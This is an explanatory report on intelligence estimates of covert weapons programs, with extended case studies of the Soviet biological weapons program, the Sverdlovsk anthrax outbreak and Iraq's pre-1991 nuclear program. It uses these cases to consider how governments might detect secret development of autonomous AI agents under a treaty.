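# Intelligence estimates of covert weapons programs and what they predict for finding secret AI agent development

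## How agencies search for secret programs and how their estimates are judged

An intelligence estimate is a formal written judgment by intelligence analysts about something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a foreign state has a secret weapons program. Governments have used estimates since the 1940s to look for covert programs, whose existence or purpose the owner hides from other states and from inspectors. Wars, defections and inspections have revealed enough about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for outsiders to check some of those estimates. Governments may need to make a similar search if they agree to limit certain kinds of AI system and want to know whether anyone is building them in secret. No agency has a public record of searching for secret AI development, so the weapons cases are the closest evidence of how well it might go.

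### From collection to decision

The most formal intelligence estimate in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which states the joint view of all the intelligence agencies and records their dissents. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), produces it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes one participant who describes estimates as judgments about the likely course of events, not predictions. A single estimate may set out more than one outcome.

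The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes how agencies produce an estimate. Senior officials, military commanders or congressional leaders ask for one. A national intelligence officer then writes terms of reference, which set the questions, the drafters and the deadline. Analysts from several agencies write a first draft, and the Council critiques it. Agency representatives go through the text line by line, attach a confidence level to each key judgment, and discuss the quality of the sources with the collectors. Britain's nearest counterpart to the Council is the Joint Intelligence Committee. An article from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recounts that the committee put its name to published assessments of Iraq's weapons.

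Agencies first collect information. Analysts then weigh it, fill the gaps with assumptions and reach a judgment, which a president, minister or legislator uses to decide what to do. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the presidential commission that investigated the 2002 estimate on Iraq found faults at several. In its *Overview of the Report*, the commission wrote that agencies had collected very little of value, that analysts were too attached to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions, and that policymakers never got a proper account of how thin the evidence was. The commission had no authority to examine what policymakers then did with the estimate. Ron Manley, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, saw part of the problem there. In his view, a government that publishes an assessment for lay readers without the usual caveats has more or less guaranteed disappointment, whatever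 anyone later finds.

### What agencies collect

Technical collection gathers evidence from intercepted communications and from satellites and other instruments, and it can show that a building has gone up or a missile has flown. Human sources are defectors, agents, whistleblowers and other people who report from inside or near a program, and they can explain what the people in the program intend. Procurement tracking follows the trade in specialized parts and materials, and it can show that a buyer is assembling a capability it has not admitted to. Open sources, such as scientific papers and public records, can show who has the relevant skills.

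In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how treaty inspectors and their governments have used these methods and observed that the resulting information is often suggestive but not decisive. A satellite image may be ambiguous, and a document from a foreign intelligence service may be forged. Some nuclear agreements therefore let inspectors visit nearly any location in a country and wipe surfaces for unexplained particles of nuclear material.

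Inspection alone has a weak record of finding secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through a system of declarations, measurements and inspections known as safeguards. Baker found that the earlier version of safeguards, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. By his count, however, every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The IAEA has depended heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

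Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, which means that the same equipment, materials or skills can serve both permitted and prohibited work. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs. Much of the equipment for making biological and chemical weapons also has ordinary commercial uses. A clear photograph of a centrifuge hall may therefore prove that the centrifuges exist without showing what they are for.

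### The four questions in an estimate

An estimate may cover whether a program exists, what it is for, how far along it is, or when it will succeed, and it helps to separate these questions.

Suppose an agency reports that Ardania, an invented state, has a hidden uranium enrichment plant under a hillside. The agency judges that the plant is for bombs, that it is a pilot facility with 200 centrifuges, and that a first bomb is ten years away. Three years later, inspectors get in and confirm that the plant exists and is for bombs, but it holds 5,000 centrifuges and Ardania already has enough material for a weapon. The agency was right about existence and purpose but badly wrong about progress and timing. Being right about the first two would be little help to a government that had planned on ten years. Analysts can also make the opposite error, counting every fermentation tank in a factory correctly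 but mistaking a vaccine maker for a weapons maker.

ODNI (2007) released the main findings of an NIE on Iran's nuclear program. The estimate looked ten years ahead, and the agencies cautioned in the scope note that such a period suits estimates of capabilities better than estimates of intentions. In their opening judgment, they said with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. That left open how soon Iran could build a bomb if it chose to. The reaction was still fierce. CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a later study of the episode, has a section headed "The Firestorm".

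### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A miss is a program that agencies fail to find or judge to be far smaller than it is. Ardania therefore counts as a miss, even though the agency had identified the right hillside. A false alarm is a program that agencies report but that does not exist or is far smaller than they report.

Detection lag is the time between the start of a covert program and the moment an outside agency correctly identifies it. If a country started a program in 2001 and an agency correctly identified it in 2009, the lag is eight years, even if the agency had a vague suspicion in 2004. Nobody can calculate the lag for a program that has stayed secret.

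Agencies want fewer misses and fewer false alarms, but with the same evidence they usually have to accept more of one to get fewer of the other. The psychologist McClelland (2011) explained why in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, using a theory that grew out of military work on radar. Evidence comes in degrees, but an analyst must either raise an alarm or stay quiet. Somebody has to decide how strong the evidence must be to raise an alarm, and that threshold determines which kind of error is more common.

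An invented example shows the trade-off. An agency watches 100 states, 10 of which have a covert program, and reduces everything it knows about each state to one score. The scores of states without a program form a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of states with one form a bell curve centered on 1.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The agency raises an alarm whenever a state's score exceeds a set threshold.

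| Threshold | Programs found | Programs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (strict) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 0 (lax) | 9 | 1 | 45 |

The evidence is the same in every row. The agency cut its misses from five to one only by accepting 39 more false alarms. McClelland's preferred yardstick ignores the threshold and measures how well the evidence separates the two groups:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

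The hit rate is the share of real programs that the agency finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent states that it wrongly reports. The function z converts each rate into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. d′ is 1.5 in all three rows. To reduce both kinds of error at once, an agency has to raise d′ by getting better sources or better analyzing the ones it has.

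When violators are rare, a larger share of alarms is false. At the lax threshold only 9 of the agency's 54 alarms are correct, because innocent states outnumber guilty ones nine to one. McClelland shows that this happens even with an excellent test, using the example of a drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. In a company of 1,000 people where 2 percent use drugs, the test flags 68 people, of whom only 19 are users. If few states or companies break a rule on AI, most alarms about them could be false for the same reason.

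Thresholds can also shift when the evidence has not. Laboratory experiments show that people change their thresholds when one kind of error starts to have worse consequences than the other. McClelland thought it reasonable to suppose that intelligence agencies do the same after a public failure, and compared this to two naval incidents. In 1987 the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The next year, in the same waters, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two incidents on different ships are consistent with the theory but do not prove it, and the experiments are better evidence. McClelland also suspected that terrorism analysts had been pushed toward overwarning, and analysts of weapons programs toward caution after the Iraq estimate.

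### What "high confidence" means

Analysts use a confidence level (high, moderate or low) to state how well their evidence supports a judgment. It differs from likelihood, which is how probable the thing being judged is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. It also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

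Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse because they are not fully independent. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that dates from 2019, illustrated this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The researchers also reported that most agencies accept the three confidence labels but disagree about the criteria for them. All put the quality of sources first, and some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. "Moderate" appeared to be the default in most products, which makes the label less informative.

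Vague wording also makes estimates hard to score afterward. McClelland searched unclassified NIEs from several years and found that they seldom used the official probability words and much more often used "could". A judgment that something could happen is very hard to prove wrong. He also reported that some recent estimates did not use the word "confidence", though the 2007 estimate on Iran is a prominent exception.

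### The same search applied to AI agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction, unlike a tool, which performs a bounded task on request. Some proposals for governing AI would permit tools but ban or restrict general autonomous agents. Under such rules, a state or company that expected a military or commercial advantage from agents would have a reason to build them in secret.

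Covert autonomous agent development means building an autonomous agent in breach of a rule against it, with the owner hiding either the project or its purpose. Hiding the purpose may be enough, because chips, engineers and training methods are dual use, as centrifuges are. A prohibited project could therefore sit inside a data center that inspectors already know about and believe is working on tools. Outsiders would have to look for violations because the violator will not declare them and inspections of declared work reveal little about work elsewhere.

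Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examined how governments could check compliance with a halt on research toward superintelligence. Such a halt would restrict different work from a rule on agents, but many of the likely violators are the same. Scher considered secret state projects with hidden data centers, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue researchers with few resources. The authorities already know about the companies and where to send inspectors, but they would first have to discover that a secret state project exists.

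After cataloging 28 possible mechanisms, Scher concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. This is an informed judgment and not the result of a trial. He noted that the search might use the methods that agencies once used against weapons programs, and he expected AI research to be harder to detect, since it leaves a smaller physical trace. How much to expect from those methods depends on how they performed the first time, and five cases supply much of the evidence:

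- Biopreparat was the Soviet organization behind a biological weapons program whose size outside agencies failed to grasp.
- Iraq before the 1991 war had a nuclear program that US agencies underestimated.
- Iraq in 2002 was the subject of an NIE that described active weapons programs and stockpiles, most of which did not exist.
- Al-Kibar was a site in Syria where, as the IAEA later concluded, the government had very likely been building a secret nuclear reactor.
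- Libya had nuclear and chemical weapons programs that US agencies assessed correctly, in the judgment of the commission that had condemned the Iraq estimate.

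## The Soviet biological weapons program that agencies failed to size

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in about 1928, so its program was more than forty years old when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention took effect in March 1975 and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators had cut two provisions from an earlier British draft: a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection. A state could therefore study dangerous microbes legally, and outsiders had no right to check the purpose of the research, whereas nuclear safeguards put inspectors inside declared plants.

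Before the signing, Soviet leaders had approved a large expansion of the program they were promising to end. Leitenberg dates the approval to the end of 1971, while *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places it sometime between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's long history of the program, published in 2012, draws heavily on interviews with scientists from its civilian side. Outsiders know much less about the military side because the armed forces have kept their records closed.

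Zilinskas attributes the decision partly to scientific ambition. The program had stalled in the 1960s, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up in genetic engineering and probably concluded that only a military argument would bring in money. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the program's most influential backer.

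Soviet officials also distrusted the United States, which had announced the end of its own program in November 1969. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists at compulsory briefings that the Americans were still at work. Leitenberg recounts that the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to send Moscow false messages about a continuing secret program, until other parts of the government found out and stopped them in 1971. He doubts that the messages affected the Soviet decision, and Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the truth. Everyone below them believed in the American program for about twenty years, even though reporters had watched the Americans destroy their stocks.

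### Weapons work under civilian cover

The expanded program had four main parts. Three belonged to the Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, and the fourth was Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organization. Zilinskas traces Biopreparat to a top-secret edict of 1971. *Biological Weapons*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 1973 as the founding year. Both dates may be right if the organization took two years to set up.

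Published figures for the program's size are hard to reconcile. The FAS page lists some forty research and production facilities for Biopreparat alone, including a dozen major complexes, but then puts the entire Soviet network at 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes with 25,000 to 32,000 staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across all four parts of the program, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. These sources probably count different things, since one complex can hold several plants. They support only a rough estimate of dozens of sites and tens of thousands of people.

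Output is even harder to state, because much of the program was reserve capacity. At least seven or eight factories stood ready for a major war, and Leitenberg reports that together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified American records, gives an estimate of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days for one such plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. The stockpile still held only conventional strains, so two decades of genetic engineering had apparently not yet added to it.

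Some later accounts overstate the program. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile, although the FAS page lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery. The aircraft sprays and small bombs the military developed could not have reached the United States, apart from Alaska. He concludes that the likely targets were Europe, NATO forces and China.

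### Early suspicions and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Western agencies knew very little about the program before the Second World War. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers who had collected information about it from Soviet prisoners of war. Zilinskas judges that some of this information was wrong but much was useful. By 1979 the CIA suspected that a military site in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow, was a biological warfare installation.

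Anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in April and May of that year. The records that Wampler and Blanton collected show how American analysts reached their judgment over the following winter. In October 1979 the CIA had only a Soviet émigré's rumor of 40 to 60 deaths. Its analysts considered a weapons accident possible but wrote that they had too little evidence to blame illegal storage of a weapons agent. Early in 1980 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported an explosion at a secret military installation and about a thousand deaths. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, as well as signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city.

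By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had concluded that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". CIA analysts called their own evidence circumstantial but compelling. The agencies had held the satellite images for months, but analysts didn't see their importance until human sources passed on a rumor that indicated where and when to look. The images showed an emergency at a military site, but not what had leaked or why the army had it.

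The Soviet government said people had eaten tainted meat. This explanation was plausible because anthrax had occurred among livestock in the region since before 1917, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Foreigners could not check it because Sverdlovsk was a closed city.

### Why some scientists believed the Soviet account

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. The evidence did not persuade him. Most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and it included no sign of the intestinal anthrax he would have expected if some victims had later eaten contaminated meat, as the agencies believed. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual.

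Another accusation from the same years hurt the agencies' credibility. In February 1982 they concluded in a special estimate that the Soviet Union had developed fungal toxins, which became known as "yellow rain", and supplied them for use in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. Investigators, including Meselson, later found the charge unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk.

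In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and presented a detailed version of the official account. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. CIA analysts disagreed and titled their 1988 report "The Deception Continues". Among other things, they criticized the Soviet claim that so many victims were men because the head of a household always got the biggest portion of meat.

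Meselson was wrong about the cause, but he had good reasons to ask for better proof. No independent investigator had visited the city or examined tissue from the dead. He was less justified in giving so much credit to case data from a government that had a strong motive to falsify it. The agencies had reached the right answer from sources that an outside scientist could not test.

### What the 1994 study proved

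Better evidence became available only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported the results in *Science* and reversed the view Meselson had defended five years earlier.

Local officials told the team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. The Russian government had used KGB files to list 68 dead so that it could compensate their families. The researchers obtained this list, interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on it, copied names and dates from gravestones, and used notes Russian pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. Preserved tissue from the autopsies showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

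The team then worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April 1979. It placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. The most useful cases were five men who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside it that began on Monday, April 2. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometers away.

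Weather records from the city's airport showed that between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. It rarely blew that way again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on April 2. Meselson told reporters that the work was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The chairman of a Russian disarmament committee had objected that a leak from the compound should have caused far more cases close to it. Meselson's team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as it thins.

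The study confirmed the agencies' main conclusion but undermined several of their reasons for it. US analysts had thought that deaths continued too long for inhalation to explain them all, so they had proposed that a second wave of victims ate contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues showed that one day's exposure was enough to explain the deaths, because inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. The CIA had also cited as evidence that the Soviets used military forces almost exclusively to handle the outbreak. Meselson's team found that civilian doctors, police and fire crews had carried out the medical response, and that soldiers had taken little or no part in it. There was also no explosion. According to people from the Soviet program, maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The first rumor of 40 to 60 deaths was much closer to the actual number than the later reports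 of a thousand or more.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range was wide because experiments on monkeys had produced very different estimates of how many spores it takes to kill. The DIA had published a figure of up to 10 kilograms in 1986, at least ten thousand times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers. The quantity mattered because a gram could have come from vaccine research, which the convention permits, whereas kilograms would point to a production line. Officials at the site said that they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues wrote that the compound's activities were still unknown, so the study traced the leak to a particular place and day but could not establish whether the work there was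 legal.

### What the defectors added

Insiders supplied the missing information about purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main research institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas gives the date as March 1989, but Leitenberg's October date fits better with the diplomatic protest that followed in March 1990.) American and British agencies had recorded many suspicions by the mid-1980s, but presidents and prime ministers had not acted on them. Pasechnik could describe the institutes and their work at first hand. According to another FAS page, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

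American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that prove Gorbachev knew about it, although Soviet officers had also been lying to him and the Politburo.

In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek and later published a memoir, *Biohazard*. Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which supported the American view of the accident. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program to President Bush early in 1992 and to the public that spring. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that after the accident the government had only moved the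 laboratories to another region. American officials learned the full extent of the replacement plant at Stepnogorsk when independent Kazakhstan let them visit in 1995.

### Whether the agencies missed it

The agencies had detected the program. In its first compliance report, in 1984, the US government stated that the Soviets maintained an offensive biological warfare program, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts. In 1986, DIA analysts went further, writing in a public report that the effort was too large for any protective or peaceful purpose and that the Soviets were rapidly applying new biotechnology to weapons. Both statements were correct, but the program still counts as a miss because the agencies thought it was far smaller than it was.

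The tenfold figure is rough. FAS does not say whether it refers to staff, sites or tonnage, and the estimates that Pasechnik's account overturned are not public. Wampler and Blanton agree that the program was underestimated. They write that even the Reagan administration's accusations understated the problem, though the administration had a political interest in making the threat look large.

The agencies also seem to have focused mostly on the military sites and understood much less about the civilian ones. In Wampler and Blanton's summaries of the declassified records, Biopreparat first appears by name in September 1992, in a memorandum that draws on former participants. Their collection centers on Sverdlovsk, so the agencies may have known of Biopreparat earlier. The records focus on anthrax, one of the 13 agents that the military had tested. The former participants described other agents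 that scientists had altered to resist antibiotics.

More photographs, or even a correct count of every building and employee, would not have shown how much of the work broke the convention, because offensive and defensive research went on side by side, often in the same institute. The FAS page reports that Biopreparat's staff divided about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. The reserve factories were harder still to judge, since a plant kept for wartime production need not make anything illegal in peacetime.

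Even finding a bomb might not have settled whether the work was offensive or defensive. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, acknowledged that a workshop at the Sverdlovsk site had built copies of American biological bombs, but he said the army had needed them to learn how to defend against an attack. He still denied that the site had caused the outbreak.

Secrecy inside the Soviet government also limited what human sources could reveal. Zilinskas writes that the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because its existence was illegal after 1972. Even managers at Biopreparat did not know how the military planned to use what they developed. From 1990 to 1993, a team led by John Hines interviewed senior Soviet planners about military strategy. The word "biological" never appears in the two volumes of results the team published. A well-placed defector from the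 nuclear forces might therefore have known nothing about the program.

The detection lag depends on how much an agency has to get right. The table counts from the decision of late 1971.

| What outsiders had established | Date | Years since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal weapons work at Sverdlovsk was likely | March 1980 | 8 |
| The Soviet Union had an offensive program | 1984 | 12 |
| The program's approximate scale and Biopreparat's part in it | October 1989 | 18 |

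Eighteen years is the fairest figure for the program as a whole. Counting from the founding of Biopreparat in 1973 gives about sixteen years, and counting from the date the convention took effect gives between fourteen and fifteen. None of these figures covers the older program, which began in 1928.

### Why visits did not settle the remaining doubts

American and British experts first entered Biopreparat in January 1991, when they visited four institutes that the defector Pasechnik had known well. The two sides had spent months negotiating the dates, sites and conditions of access, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare innocent explanations. Although the team had Pasechnik's detailed account to guide it, the hosts at Obolensk kept it out of the parts of the main building that mattered most, including the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers.

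Yeltsin promised in 1992 to close the program and dismiss the officers who ran it, but Leitenberg reports that they kept their posts. After more defections, the American and British governments concluded that work was still going on that September. They pressed Russia into a joint statement, usually called the trilateral agreement, in which it agreed to open its Ministry of Defense's biological facilities. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to do this, and the talks ended in 1996 without access to the military sites.

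Visits worked much better where the hosts had something to gain. American and European programs paid to convert the former weapons sites of Biopreparat and the Ministry of Agriculture to civilian use, which gave foreigners regular access. Leitenberg considers it established that those sites went on to do legitimate work. The remaining doubts concern three Ministry of Defense laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the program's most important facilities "remain inaccessible to outsiders to this day" (quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

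As a result, outsiders cannot say when the program ended, or whether all of it did. Zilinskas believes parts of it survive and could become the basis for a new program. Both researchers point to a 2012 statement in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. The statement is weak evidence of what any laboratory is doing, since the same list included "psychophysical" weapons, but it is hard to dismiss because the laboratories are closed to outsiders.

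Leitenberg noted in 2014 that the US government still questioned Russia's compliance with the convention in its annual declarations. In its April compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) again examined Russia's biological activities, along with those of China, Iran and North Korea.

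## Iraq's hidden nuclear program before the 1991 war

Outsiders know far more about Iraq's nuclear program than about the Soviet biological one, because Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to let inspectors in. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and had accepted IAEA safeguards, yet it ran a weapons program alongside those safeguards for about a decade. American agencies suspected that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but they did not know where most of the work was happening or how his scientists planned to make the material for it.

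### From Osirak to secret plants

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad. Reactors turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb, and Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak to make one. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike substantially delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. A Belfer Center policy brief takes a similar view of the reactor and argues that Iraq wanted it to gain experience it could use if it later obtained a more suitable reactor outside safeguards.

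In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer drew on several new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical path. The older view is that the strike may have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991. Both views may be partly right, since Iraq could have lost time on the technology while becoming more determined to fund it.

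The strike on Osirak made Iraq's nuclear program harder to monitor. Foreign engineers had built the reactor, and the IAEA knew where it was, but Iraq declared none of the enrichment plants that followed.

### The enrichment method that few expected

Iraq had no suitable reactor, so it concentrated on enriching uranium. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, but a bomb needs uranium that is mostly the lighter uranium-235. The two are hard to separate because their weights differ by only about 1 percent.

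Iraq put much of its effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses machines called calutrons. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The lighter atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so they land in a different collector. If the beam travels a half circle with a radius of one meter, the two kinds of uranium land about 13 millimeters apart. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely gave them up because they required large amounts of labor and electricity and another method was cheaper.

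A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas at high speed in a cylinder. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine's effect is so small, a plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them in sequence. Centrifuges use much less power than calutrons, but they require precise engineering, and Iraq had foreign help with them.

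FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of IAEA reports, describes Iraq's electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) program and its extent as the major discovery of the inspections. Iraq had EMIS facilities at Al Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, equipment at Tuwaitha, and a plant at Al Jesira to produce uranium tetrachloride, the compound that calutrons use. It also had centrifuge facilities at Al Rashdiya and Al Furat.

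Iraq's scientists explored other routes at the same time. They told the IAEA that they had developed a chemical enrichment process to supply the calutrons with partly enriched uranium and increase their output. They also extracted about five grams of plutonium from material irradiated in an older research reactor, and they planned a 40-megawatt reactor that could have produced much more. Running several routes was expensive, but the failure of one would not end the program.

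### Two nuclear targets and more than twenty sites

On January 16, 1991, just before the air campaign began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. FAS reports that inspectors uncovered more than 20 sites involved in the nuclear program and described 16 of them as main facilities. A target list understates what analysts suspected, since planners may leave out sites they are unsure about, but the difference is too large to explain by caution alone. When the IAEA dismantled the program, it blew up more than 50,000 square meters of floor space and destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment.

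GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the same problem among nuclear, biological and chemical targets as a group. Wartime assessments had concluded that bombing destroyed 16 of the 21 sites in that group. But planners had sorted sites by their main activity, so an air base that also stored such weapons counted as an air base. They had also not identified every possible site. The success rate therefore applied only to the sites planners had listed in that group.

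The Americans knew about some sites but had misread their purpose. Pentagon spokesman Pete Williams said in October 1991 that aircraft never attacked the Furat plant because it had looked like a general industrial site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). A CIA report, *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf War*, describes the plant as an empty shell at the time. It could have produced centrifuges and housed at least a pilot enrichment plant, but an empty industrial building could also have had many civilian uses.

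US Central Command also misread Al Qaim. In September 1990 it listed the site among places related to chemical and biological warfare. After the war, Iraq declared a plant there that produced yellowcake, the uranium concentrate from which enrichment starts.

### How close Iraq was to a bomb

Analysts also seem to have overestimated how long Iraq would need to build a nuclear weapon. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the war, said in an August 2002 speech that top analysts had told him Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a weapon, but that it had turned out to be much closer, perhaps within a year. Cheney was arguing for action against Iraq at the time, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

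The IAEA found no indication that Iraq had built a weapon or had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. Baker gives 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount of highly enriched uranium the agency associates with a single bomb. A few grams is less than a thousandth of that, so by this measure Iraq's own enrichment plants had produced very little.

Iraq also had reactor fuel. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, it held almost 14 kilograms of fresh uranium from Russia, enriched to 50 percent, and a little over 12 kilograms from France, enriched to 93 percent. At those enrichment levels, the fuel contained between 18 and 19 kilograms of uranium-235. That is well short of the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms, although critics of that figure think a bomb needs much less. The fuel was under IAEA safeguards, but Iraqi officials later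 admitted that they had intended to divert it after the agency's routine inspection in November 1990 and enrich it further.

At talks in Baghdad in August 1995, the IAEA learned more about this plan, which Iraq had adopted shortly after invading Kuwait. In judging what a crash program might have achieved, the agency assumed that Iraq would have solved the remaining technical problems. Braut-Hegghammer gives the program more credit, concluding that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability in 1991 despite what she calls gross inefficiencies.

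These accounts differ partly because they concern different supplies of uranium. Cheney's figure of about a year is plausible only for a single bomb made from diverted fuel, and only if the design work had gone well. An arsenal would have depended on enrichment plants that had produced almost nothing. Planners who expected five to ten years of warning would have been wrong about a single bomb, but perhaps not about an arsenal.

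### Why outsiders missed so much

Analysts had little reason to look for calutrons. Other states had moved on to more efficient methods, and a government in a hurry seemed unlikely to choose a technology from the 1940s. Much of the technical literature was public, so Iraq could learn a lot without asking for outside help. A calutron plant has large magnets and a heavy power supply, and satellite images may show some of the supporting structures, but analysts have to consider calutrons as a possibility before they can recognize what those structures are for.

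Baker notes that Iraq did some of its secret work next door to facilities the IAEA was visiting. The inspectors' task was to confirm that declared nuclear material was where Iraq said it was, and before the war it was. David Kay, who led early inspections after the war, believed that Iraq had cleverly manipulated the prewar inspections.

This weakness was part of the design. Safeguards agreements dated from a time when governments would not accept wide-ranging inspections. Negotiators also seem to have assumed that most countries could not manage a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone, and that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant. Baker cautions that experts usually offer these explanations with little documentary evidence. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq.

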